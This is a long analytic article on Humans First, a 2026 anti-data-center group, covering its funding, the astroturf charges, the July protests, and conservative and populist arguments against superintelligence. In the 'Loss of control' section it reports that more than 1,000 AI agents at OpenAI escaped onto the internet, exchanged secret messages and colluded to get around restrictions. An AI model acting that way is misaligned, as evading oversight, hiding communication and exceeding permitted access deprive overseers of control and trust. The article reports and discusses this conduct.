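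By August the group had repaid none of the loan from CAIS. Kremer told Transformer that she planned to speed up fundraising over the next several months to pay it back, but she declined to say how much it was. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether CAIS covered a few early bills or most of the first year's budget. The terms also matter, because CAIS would have some power over the group if it could demand repayment at any time, but would in effect have made a donation if it never asked for the money back.

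CAIS itself had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. Schachtel puts the total at more than $12 million without giving an end date, so he may have counted later grants. Coefficient Giving's money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. He therefore has ties to two of the companies whose offices the bus visited in October.

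Schachtel thinks this makes the group's complaints about "Big AI" hypocritical. It does look that way, especially since Kremer has accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of censorship. But campaigning against Anthropic would be an odd way for a wealthy backer to protect his interests. The March campaign asked politicians to refuse the company's money, and the bus later took protesters to its offices. Nothing published about the grants or the loan suggests that Moskovitz chose those targets or even knew about them.

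Kremer denied in May that the group had taken any of his money. "I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner. She also said that his donations to CAIS had stopped several years earlier, and that the group was already separate from CAIS when she arrived. Her denial that the group took his money could be literally true, because the loan came from CAIS. Transformer's total for the grants doesn't show when the last one was made, so it can't be used to check whether his donations had stopped. Even if they had, CAIS could have lent the group money he gave years earlier.

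Her claim about the separation is the weakest. CAIS employees founded the new corporation in January, around the time Steinhauser recommended her. It was a separate legal entity from the day they filed the papers, but it started with money borrowed from CAIS, which it still owed in August.

Critics also cite a much larger figure from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, which calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years on left-of-center causes, grants to nonprofits, lobbying and other activities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and it is a major source of money for AI safety work. The Washington Examiner includes the total in its account of Humans First's origins, but the figure covers a whole network's spending and does not show what Humans First received.

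Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Within weeks it was running a national bus tour, which would have needed money for fuel, hotels and staff. A nonprofit formed in January 2026 that uses a calendar tax year would normally have to file its first full tax return in May 2027. The return would show total income and debts, though charities can usually withhold donors' names from the public copy.

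### Was it astroturf?

Astroturfing means disguising a campaign that an organization runs or pays for as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. The alleged sponsor made the charge especially damaging in this case. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had cast effective altruism as a villain for promoting AI "doom". Critics cited in the article call the administration's campaign a distraction from the public's own growing concern. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already claimed that Open Philanthropy bought a worldwide publicity campaign about godlike AI. The organization told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also believed in its benefits.

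Schachtel applied this argument to Humans First in his March essay. He wrote that the effective altruists had trouble reaching conservatives because their donors were Bay Area progressives, so they built a group that presented itself as populist and recruited Allen to make it credible. Sacks shared the essay on X half an hour into the Manhattan town hall, and his post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the essay "troubling". Transformer later wrote that such criticism was not widespread, which is hard to reconcile with the number of views.

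Several of Schachtel's facts are correct. CAIS employees did incorporate the group, and CAIS had taken millions from Moskovitz's foundation. CAIS replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", a strange position given its funding history. Schachtel also wrote that the group's early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organizations aligned with effective altruism. The charge is fair to the extent that Humans First, in the winter of 2026, called itself a movement of everyday people before many had joined.

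Other parts of the essay are weaker. Schachtel calls the group a "censorship vehicle" but quotes no Humans First proposal to restrict political speech. The Florida bill did raise a real civil liberties problem other than censorship, because checking children's ages online can mean collecting identity documents from everybody. His account of Allen as a recruit also conflicts with Allen's long record of opposing AI on *War Room*. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," Allen told NBC News. Schachtel cites a January meeting in New Orleans that produced a joint declaration on AI. The Verge confirms that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, invited the participants it spoke to, but the invitations don't show that he or the institute controls them.

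The organizers were also fairly open about the group's connection to CAIS when reporters asked, so "hidden" is too strong a word for it. Both NBC News and Spitfire learned of CAIS's role from people at the Manhattan meeting, weeks after the launch. Schachtel's complaint that the founders were missing from the group's website is reasonable, and it is also reasonable to object that the size of the loan was not disclosed.

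In June, Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center, found from the group's privacy policy that it used Action Network, an organizing platform built for progressive causes. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien treated this as a sign that the group's conservatism was false. A simpler explanation is that the group adopted a tool common among left-wing organizers when it had a left coalition, then kept it after the split. Berrien also had the order of events backwards when he described the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position. The NBC report he relied on dates from March, before the group declared itself conservative.

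After the July protests, the accusation changed. Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, reported for Fox News that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped with the events. Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, went further and concluded that they were behind Humans First itself. Their presence is better evidence against that conclusion than for it, because Humans First had told Axios in June that anyone could take part, and a Green Party chapter that puts its name on a local protest is acting for its own reasons. The "conservative" label is misleading as a description of the crowds, but the mix of protesters also makes it harder to believe that the crowds were a front for one sponsor.

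Kremer responded mostly by defending her character, saying that she was not for sale and had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months before. Kremer (2026) had used the same language in an April op-ed, telling AI billionaires that "our values and movement are not for sale". Her record makes it easy to believe that nobody bought her politics, but the question about the loan remains, because an organization can depend on a lender even if its chair is sincere.

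Some of her opponents were no more open about money. Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action. The Innovation Council, which publicly mocked the July turnout, supports Trump's plan to speed up AI development. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) points out that Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network as Leading the Future, does not have to report its donors.

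CAIS paid to start Humans First, but this funding explains little about why people came to its protests. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, had been fighting a planned data center there. She learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a reporter on the day of the protest. She said she got involved through a Facebook ad. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for such ads, only posts inviting local groups to sign up. Most of the protesters it interviewed knew little about the organization beyond its name.

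Much of the opposition elsewhere formed without Humans First. Bart and Amy Snyder, Republican farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, did not know what a data center was before they discovered that a developer planned to build one 300 yards from their home and use more than 4 million gallons of water a day. According to the Miami Herald, Bart Snyder sued to stop the project and funded a campaign against three county officials who had supported it.

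In other places, people were worried about AI before they got involved with groups that had some of the same funding. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became concerned when an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He then held a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which receives donations from some people with ties to effective altruism, and went on to speak at other churches and help draft educational materials for faith leaders. In Boise, Jack and Cathryn Gardner started a local branch of PauseAI, a group with some effective altruist funding, after Jack found that AI had made songs using copyrighted music. The funders helped give them, and people already worried about well water in Indiana, an organization and something to do.

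## The national day of protest on 18 July 2026

Humans First held its first national day of protest on Saturday, July 18, 2026, eight weeks before the bus left Texas. When the group announced the event in June, it told Axios it had planned rallies in at least 13 places in five states: Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. Three days before the protests, *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) put the number of states at 37. By that Saturday, rallies were planned in at least 125 locations, according to Reuters' *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to the agency's final story, *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026).

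Humans First reached 142 protests by choosing a date, advertising the rallies on a website and inviting local groups to sign themselves up. Some of the groups that signed up were already fighting a particular project. In Chesapeake, Virginia, the protesters belonged to Save the Dismal, which wants to keep data centers from polluting a nearby swamp, and the city council had already rejected one proposal, according to WTKR's *Chesapeake protesters join national day of protest against data centers*.

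The count mostly shows how widely the opposition had spread. Somebody in each of those places was willing to organize a protest on the same day, which a new group with a small staff could not easily have faked. But the count doesn't reflect how many people attended each rally, or whether the local group formed because of the announcement or would have protested that month anyway.

It is also unclear whether anybody checked all 142 sites. Reuters does not say who counted them, and the changes in the state figures suggest that they came from a sign-up list. On Wednesday, Plautz reported at least 18 rallies in Texas. Late on Friday, Reuters reported 16, and the final figure was 18 again. WTKR gave a national total of "more than 50", probably from an older list. Some of the listed protests may never have happened, but only a very large error would change the basic finding that people protested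 in most of the country.

Texas, a Republican state where developers are building many data centers, had the most protests. Georgia had 11, California had eight, and Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana had seven each. Those six states had 58 of the 142 protests, and the other 36 states averaged a little over two each. Four of the six were on Humans First's original list in June, so the ranking partly reflects where the group started organizing.

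Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, told Reuters that he had no immediate national or city counts of protesters, but that "we were thrilled with the turnout". But local organizers said that fewer people than expected had come in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, and they had traveled there from the smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers. Tyler, Texas, also drew about a dozen. In California's Imperial County, an organizer counted around 50 in heat above 100 degrees.

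### Kenilworth, New Jersey

Kenilworth is a two-square-mile borough of about 8,500 people. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to customers such as OpenAI and Google, is building a $1.8 billion data center there on the site of the drug company Merck's former headquarters. CoreWeave broke ground in November 2025 with the help of a $250 million state tax credit, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*.

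Many residents didn't find out what the construction was until the following spring. Some heard about it from high school students who went door to door, according to *Community rallies against construction of giant data center in small NJ town* (Yates, 2026). In May, residents brought cowbells and whistles to a council meeting. More than 100 people crowded into another on June 16 that ran for nearly five hours.

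The protest on July 18 was smaller than that meeting. Transformer counted more than 30 people and Spitfire News more than 40. They marched to the construction site despite bad weather. Smoke from Canadian wildfires had made the air unhealthy, the area was under a flood watch, and by the afternoon the rain was heavy enough to flood the roads.

A local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, led the event. Its supporters agreed on little else. Jennifer Wilkes, from nearby Roselle Park, told The New Republic that she supported Trump and, in most circumstances, his immigration agents. Tony Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest on a local highway, came in a "Free Palestine" shirt. Wilkes did not recognize the name Humans First. When the reporter asked whether someone else might be directing the protest, she said she belonged to about six volunteer groups around New Jersey and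 that calling the protest astroturf was "asinine".

The dates support her, because residents were disrupting council meetings in May, a month before Humans First announced anything. The national group can't have created the opposition in Kenilworth, but it did bring reporters. Renee Spaziani, one of the organizers, told Spitfire News that many traditional journalists ignored the local group's requests for coverage, but at least four outlets sent reporters on July 18.

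Linda Karlovitch, the borough's mayor, defends the project, saying that CoreWeave will pay substantial property taxes and that the data center will use no water because its cooling system is a closed loop. Opponents dispute the claim about water, which in any case doesn't address their complaints about electricity, noise and fumes from the construction. Spitfire News reports that local journalists found CoreWeave had written the mayor's talking points. The points may still be true, but using the company's script was a poor way to reassure people who already thought the council was working for CoreWeave.

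The protesters' claim to speak for the community also has a weakness, because many of the coalition's members live outside Kenilworth. Alyssa Magnifico, 22, discovered the project when noisy work began about 200 feet from her house in Union, a much larger neighboring township. She lives closer to the site than many of the people who approved it, but she can't vote in Kenilworth. The protesters wanted to recall the council members, which only Kenilworth voters can do. Wanda España, another Union resident, was sure that the data center would have lost "had they put this to a vote", but the result might depend on which town voted.

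### Charles Town, West Virginia

Paul Steidler, a critic of the protests, attended the demonstration in Charles Town, about an hour's drive from the country's densest cluster of data centers. In *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, he reports that two activists were present when it began at 10:30 a.m. and that the crowd peaked at 12 to 15 before he left, soon after 11. Nearly all of them were elderly. They held signs, were mostly quiet and behaved respectfully. The only press he noticed was a German television crew. He concluded that Humans First was "at best" off to a slow start.

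Steidler was writing for the Lexington Institute, a think tank near Washington that is best known for its work on defense and has taken money from defense contractors. He doesn't say whether any company with a stake in data centers also supports the institute. He supports data centers himself, arguing that Loudoun County, Virginia, has room for "many, many more" and that the existing ones keep property taxes low.

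His figures are believable, however, because they are close to what the organizers reported in Atlanta and Tyler, and he admitted that he couldn't tell whether a few people standing nearby were part of the event. He stayed for little more than half an hour, so he may have missed some late arrivals. Better evidence of poor turnout is the comparison with one of the "No Kings" protests against Trump earlier in the year, when 900 people gathered in Charles Town and 600 in nearby Martinsburg, according to Stansbury Forum's *Between the Rivers* (2026), a sympathetic account. The area also had its own data center dispute, so a lack of local interest in the subject doesn't obviously explain the low turnout.

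Steidler's other conclusions are weaker. He says there is "no evidence" that Humans First is conservative, because one demonstrator chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a shirt for a Democratic candidate. But the group had invited anyone to join, so the views of two demonstrators in Charles Town are weak evidence of its politics. Steidler also points out that the group organized the day through a website, emails and texts, which all depend on data centers. España would probably have agreed, since she uses Microsoft's AI assistant at work. She objected to a huge new complex near people's homes, and people can oppose that while still using data centers.

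Loudoun County has hundreds of operating and proposed data centers, yet he found no protest there. Perhaps residents have accepted them because of the tax revenue, as he suggests. Or perhaps nobody in the county signed up, since people may oppose data centers most strongly before the first one is built.

The five sites with usable counts (Kenilworth, Charles Town, Atlanta, Tyler and Imperial County) averaged roughly 25 people each. If the rest were similar, about 3,500 people protested nationwide, though a few large rallies elsewhere could raise that figure a lot. That would be a small crowd for a national movement, but attendance at a Saturday rally is a poor measure of how many people oppose a project. Opponents in Imperial County had collected thousands of signatures, and the June council meeting in Kenilworth had drawn more than twice as many people as the protest there. Residents seem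 to turn up in larger numbers when an official who can change the decision is present.

### Stopping a project or getting better terms

The organizers who spoke to Reuters wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect natural resources and people's health, and provide benefits such as well-paid union jobs. They also wanted a way to hold developers accountable for broken promises. According to Axios, the rallies' website listed secrecy first among the dangers of data centers, followed by water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. The complaint about secrecy largely concerned the nondisclosure agreements that some local officials had signed with developers.

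Most of these demands can be met only if the data center is built. A union can't negotiate wages on a project that the county has rejected, and a developer that withdraws has no commitments to fulfill. In Kenilworth, by contrast, protesters used their signs to tell CoreWeave to get out and chanted that data centers "have got to go". Transformer described the protesters' shared goal as stopping development "now".

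Other protesters took positions in between. Lee Damore, a Chesapeake resident, told WTKR that he did not oppose data centers in general but wanted the city to put them where they wouldn't harm residents. In Lexington, North Carolina, the organizer Jessica Bruff hoped that officials would say, "Hey, let's slow down." *Lexington, Walnut Cove residents join nationwide anti-data center protests* (Laissle, 2026) reports that her county's commissioners had just told their staff to draft a six-month moratorium, while those in Stokes County, where residents also protested, had rejected a similar measure.

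On its June campaign page, Humans First had already rejected a national moratorium. In July, Kremer and some of the other organizers told Reuters that they also did not support statewide moratoriums like the one New York had adopted that week.

That is harder to reconcile with the rest of the page, which defends every American's right to protect "their community and their state". If a state may protect itself, New York presumably may too. Kremer could answer that a statewide ban, like a national one, overrules any town that wants a data center, and that the people nearest the site should decide. This principle would allow a county moratorium like the one under discussion in North Carolina. It would also be convenient for a Republican organizer who did not want to endorse a Democratic governor's policy.

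The difference between the group and its protesters may matter less in practice than on paper. On the same page, the group celebrates canceled projects, recalled officials and town councils that voters have thrown out. A group that encourages every community to fight could block a large share of new construction without supporting a ban. The group's view of national policy probably made no difference to somebody in Kenilworth who wanted one building stopped.

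### AI in the day's message

The day's demands did not include any about superintelligence, and the word does not appear on the June campaign page. Protesters often brought up AI itself, though often as a threat to the water supply. In Kenilworth, they chalked "NO AI" on the ground and shouted "We want water, not AI!" Magnifico said that she and her friends never used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Eva Cardona, the first-time activist who organized the protest in Tyler, came closer to expressing concern about the technology's future. She told Reuters that she was alarmed by "unregulated AI" and its rapid growth, and wanted to do more than write a Facebook post.

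Kremer was much more direct. In her June announcement she had attacked both the data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". The day before the protests, The New Republic quoted her as warning that the technology "could wipe us off the face of the planet", though she did not say how. Many people who fear extinction from AI are thinking of superintelligence, but weaker systems could also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

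Kremer's warning had little to do with the organizers' demands, since a company could meet all of them and still train the system she fears. Stopping construction would at least deny the company some computing power, but she did not support the broad moratoriums that would do this on a large scale. Transformer reports that she was meeting lawmakers in Washington as late as July 22, four days after the protests, to argue for AI safety in general as well as against data centers.

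## Bannon, Sanders and the conservative case against superintelligence

Three days after the bus left Texas, Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke from the same stage in Washington in favor of much stricter limits on AI. Bannon hosts *War Room*, the show where Joe Allen worked before he helped start Humans First. Sanders, a socialist from Vermont who sits as an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence outright. Bannon had signed a public demand 11 months earlier to prohibit it. The organizers of the bus tour hardly mentioned superintelligence.

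### The Pro-Human Assembly

Bannon and Sanders spoke on Tuesday, September 15, at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day meeting meant to push Congress to act faster on AI. The organizer was the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The program also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy from several denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Several hundred people came, according to a New York Times figure repeated in Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). The timing was lucky for the organizers. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and on Monday AI-related stocks fell worldwide after the heads of several labs called for a slowdown, as Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge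 AI restrictions* (2026) noted.

Sanders spoke first. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said. He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, accused Congress of ignoring the danger under both parties, and called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". He wanted Trump to use a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, due the following week, to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

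Bannon, who followed him, took nearly the opposite position on China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called on the United States to keep every part of its AI industry out of the Chinese Communist Party's reach, a "quarantine" that would come before any regulation at home. China would get no American chips, including those it now buys on the black market. He said this would have to be done by "executive action" because he thought Congress would take too long to pass a law.

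Both men attacked the "oligarchs" of the technology industry and thought the existing limits on AI were far too weak, but they agreed on little else. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years and that companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the firm.

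An executive order would be much quicker than a law, but the next president could cancel it, and the current one showed no sign of issuing it. Sanders's bill would last longer if it passed, which was unlikely in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Bannon were a little closer on China than they sounded, because the bill lists export controls among the ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Both could support keeping advanced chips out of China, though they would still disagree about whether to invite Xi to talks.

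Bannon also had to explain why a president he supports opposed regulation. He blamed the technology companies, according to Reuters, but that explanation had just become harder to defend. On Saturday Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and three of his rivals had endorsed the idea. On Sunday Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". That weekend he was more hostile to a slowdown than the heads of the biggest labs said they were, though investors and other firms may still have influenced him.

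### The Statement on Superintelligence

Bannon had first joined people from the left on this issue on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed him among the signatories with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. In the one-sentence statement, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

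Other signatories from the right included Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, and two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. They signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is less demanding than the more usual definition.

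The demand is milder than Sanders's bill. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone could sign it and still vote against a permanent ban. It also doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how anyone would enforce it or who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and Bannon and Sanders disagree about these details. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures from people who could not have agreed on a law.

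Most Americans seem to agree with the signatories, though the institute overstated how many. In a poll released with the statement, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. From the second figure, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of support for the statement. A later survey of 1,004 likely voters found 69 percent in favor of a prohibition. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) explains that this survey used pairs of opposing statements, a format that may produce firmer opinions than people hold about a technology that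 doesn't exist yet.

The list of names grew to more than 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute later showed 134,015. In March 2026 a coalition of conservatives, progressives, labor unions and faith groups announced a longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The third of its 33 principles repeats the superintelligence demand almost word for word. Bannon, Beck, Kim, Allen and Humans First endorsed the declaration.

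Humans First is therefore on record as wanting a prohibition on superintelligence, though nobody on the bus seems to have mentioned it. But Allen appears on the list under the group's name, so the endorsement probably dates from before he left over the April split. Endorsing 33 principles also takes far less money and effort than running a national bus tour, and the organizers chose data centers as the tour's subject.

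### God's creation

Allen's objection to AI begins with transhumanism, which he described to Blaze Media as a quest "to go beyond the human". His book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), describes it as a great merger of humankind with the machine. He told Transformer that the belief is all too common among the people leading the AI boom. He said Christians should be especially concerned because transhumanists assert that human invention can supersede God's creation.

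This argument needs the premise that human limits are good for us, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supplied it. He told a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that people are "creatures—not gods". In *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office, he argues that frailty teaches humility and suffering teaches compassion. "Our limits make us something better than powerful," he said. On this view, engineers who try to abolish human limits mistake a gift for a defect, and superintelligence is the most ambitious version of that mistake. An essay in Blaze Media's quarterly magazine divides the fight over AI into a material one, over water, electricity and jobs, and a spiritual one, where the first issue is whether the builders of superintelligence are making a god.

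Allen would object to superintelligence even if it were proven safe. The outcome he fears most is a reliable, obedient superintelligence that lets people merge with machines and live for centuries, and government or church ownership would not reassure him. His opposition is more fundamental than that of most AI safety researchers, many of whom would welcome a machine they could trust.

But Allen is objecting to the ambition to alter people, which overlaps only partly with superintelligence. A company might build a superintelligent system to design power plants and have no interest in altering anybody. Other companies already put implants in people's brains without superintelligence. The argument also depends on a line between repairing people and replacing them, since few Christians object to eyeglasses and pacemakers, which also overcome natural limits. Allen has joked about how blurred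 the line is. He told the podcast Hearts of Oak that "transhuman editor" might be an accurate title for his job at *War Room*, because being in front of a screen around the clock had made him a kind of cyborg.

The evangelical signatories of the 2025 statement object to different things. Moore wants powerful AI tools that help cure diseases, but calls superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and also unnecessary. Kim objects to racing toward superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which implies that he might accept it with them. Only Moore objects in principle, and even he puts the danger first. In Berkeley, Kremer dismissed the idea of machine souls, which is the closest anyone on the bus tour is known to have come to a religious objection.

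### Unelected companies

"The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," Bannon told the assembly. Kremer made a similar complaint to Transformer, saying that technology companies had bought off everybody in Washington, then people in the state governments, and had now reached the county commissions. She said the companies had "built a moat around the White House", but that the people were the one thing they could not buy off.

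The populist argument is the easiest to share with Sanders, who said when he announced his bill that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". It also appeals to people in AI safety such as Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at the Center for AI Safety and told Transformer in a personal capacity that "we don't want the elite to go and make all these decisions". The argument also connects most directly to Imperial and Brigham City. A resident who learns about a data center after the county has signed an agreement has the same grievance, on a smaller scale, as a citizen who learns from the news that a company plans to build something smarter than humanity.

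The argument is usually about who would own superintelligence. If Congress or a national referendum approved building it, a consistent populist would have to accept the result or find another objection. Safety research wouldn't settle the matter, because a perfectly safe system could still belong to five companies. The second condition in the 2025 statement, public buy-in, directly addresses the populist complaint. The first condition is awkward for populists because it gives scientists a veto over something the public might want, and Bannon's audience doesn't usually think experts should overrule voters.

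Hawley's version goes further. He said that because there is only one God, Americans allow no man or class of men to rule over them. If superintelligence would give whoever controlled it more power than any election could take back, it shouldn't matter much whether that person was a chief executive or a president. This is an objection to the technology itself. It also counts against Bannon's remedy, since he wants one man in the White House to decide. However, an order to stop building something is less dangerous than an order to build it.

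### Work and family

Hawley warned that AI would put millions of Americans out of work, and Sanders worried that young people would find it harder to start a career. Hawley cited one AI chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Executives have some reason to exaggerate what their products can replace. But if superintelligence means a machine that outperforms everybody at most mental tasks, it's hard to see why employers would keep paying people to do those tasks.

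Safety would make this problem worse, because companies would give far more work to an AI system they could trust. Whether a change of ownership would help depends on why people need jobs. If they mainly need the income, the government could tax the machines and send everyone a check, and the Pro-Human Declaration includes the principle that the benefits of AI should be shared broadly. But Hawley said that the transhumanist ideal "rejects the common man's worth", and a monthly check might seem to the recipient to confirm that nobody needs him. For a conservative who thinks that way, the loss of work is a reason to oppose superintelligence, whoever owns it. The same reason applies to much weaker systems, so a prohibition on superintelligence alone would come too late for many workers.

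The argument from family has the best evidence but the weakest connection to superintelligence. Hawley pointed to internal documents in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and to a teenager whom, he said, ChatGPT had encouraged to kill himself. Both cases involved ordinary chatbots, available to anybody with a phone. Hawley called for strict technical standards and perhaps age checks, which would not stop the labs from training larger models.

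Another, longer-term worry is that AI could supplant family, friendship, faith communities and local ties, which one of the declaration's principles says it should not do. A more capable companion would presumably be better at this, because it would be more patient and interesting than a tired husband or a distracted friend. Even if an engineer certified such a system as safe and a user was happy with it, the Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed the declaration, would probably still count it as a loss.

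### Loss of control

The last conservative argument comes from AI safety. Moore wrote of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Kim warned against machines "we cannot control". Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who signed the statement, gave a conservative reason to take the researchers seriously even if we aren't sure they are right. When people who study AI warn of extinction, he said, "prudence demands we listen".

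They could point to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to the announcement of Sanders's bill, more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a leading lab could not reliably supervise the systems it already had. The argument that AI could cause human extinction also assumes that control will become harder as the systems improve and that researchers won't catch up in time. Many people at the labs believe both. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) contrasts Sanders's view with that of critics who dismiss talk of extinction as hype and would rather people paid attention to harms on a human scale.

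A public agency could lose control of a superintelligent system as easily as a company could, so this argument doesn't depend on who owns the system. If somebody proved that the technology was safe, the argument would no longer apply, and conservatives who had relied on it alone would have no reason left to object.

The warning of extinction in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* never convinced Allen, and he does not rely on it. He told Transformer that people now needed to wake up to the "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives" about AI, rather than to AI itself. Yet he spent months planning a movement with the center's leaders, and his name is on the Pro-Human Declaration with those of several of the center's employees.

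Allen and the safety researchers can consistently support the same prohibition for different reasons. They can work together as long as superintelligence is unsafe and Allen considers it impious. If the researchers solved the control problem, many of them would want to lift the prohibition, but Allen would not.

Allen's idea that their warnings could support a social movement even if exaggerated is more troubling, because some people would join out of fear of a forecast that one of the movement's founders did not believe. He could reasonably reply that an exaggerated risk may still be real, and that a small chance of catastrophe is worth organizing against. But he would then be obliged to tell recruits that he thinks the chance is small.

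### The argument about China

Republican leaders mostly didn't dispute this, but they said America could not risk slowing down. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the weekend before the assembly. He said that if Congress rushed to regulate, the country would lose the race, which would threaten every American.

Johnson's argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will gain an enormous advantage, and that China will keep developing it if America stops. If both are true, an American pause only changes who builds it first.

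Sanders rejects the second assumption. He thinks Chinese leaders might also prefer not to build something they can't control. In April 2026 he held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol with American researchers and, by video, Chinese ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). The panel was evidence that some scientists in China share his fears, but scientists don't decide policy in Beijing, and neither government would trust a treaty without a way to check on the other. Inspectors could find the largest data centers fairly easily from the power they use, but they would have more trouble finding out whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

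Bannon accepts that China will keep developing AI, and he proposes to cut off its supply of chips so that America can slow down without losing its lead. Amodei reasoned similarly when he wrote that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed. But smugglers already get chips into China, as Bannon acknowledged, and a complete cutoff would give Chinese firms a strong reason to make better ones of their own. It might also end any hope of the treaty that Sanders wants. Bannon would regulate AI at home only after the quarantine, and the companies could argue for years that it was not yet finished.

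A third answer is to reject the first assumption. If nobody can control a superintelligent machine, the country that builds it first has won nothing, and Trump's remark about winning makes no sense. For the country to win, the machine would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it, as I.J. Good hoped long ago. This is the best reply to Johnson about superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to weaker AI, which armies and hackers can control well enough to use. A government could therefore agree never to build superintelligence and still race to within one training run of it. Allen can't use this reply with much conviction because he doubts the forecasts behind it. He would have to argue instead that a country that beat China by merging its people with machines would have given up what it was defending.

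Some conservatives would also worry about government power. Johnson said that companies, not Congress, should police safety. Under Sanders's bill, federal officials would monitor frontier AI at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they would need access to the most powerful technology in the country. The next administration would inherit that access. The declaration's endorsers tried to address this by opposing both government and corporate decrees. They also added a principle that AI must not curtail speech or religious practice, but did not propose a way to enforce it.

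Casar answered that the most advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck, so there is a lot of room between the present rules and tyranny. A conservative might also point to Trump's own administration, which, according to Transformer, had by August put export controls on models it considered dangerous. The federal government was already deciding which AI systems companies could release, even though no slowdown was in place.

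## Marches on the same offices by AI safety groups

By the time the bus reached San Francisco, other protesters had been marching on the same offices since March to ask for a slowdown. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, organized most of these marches. Its one demand concerns what the heads of the labs should promise each other, not where data centers are built.

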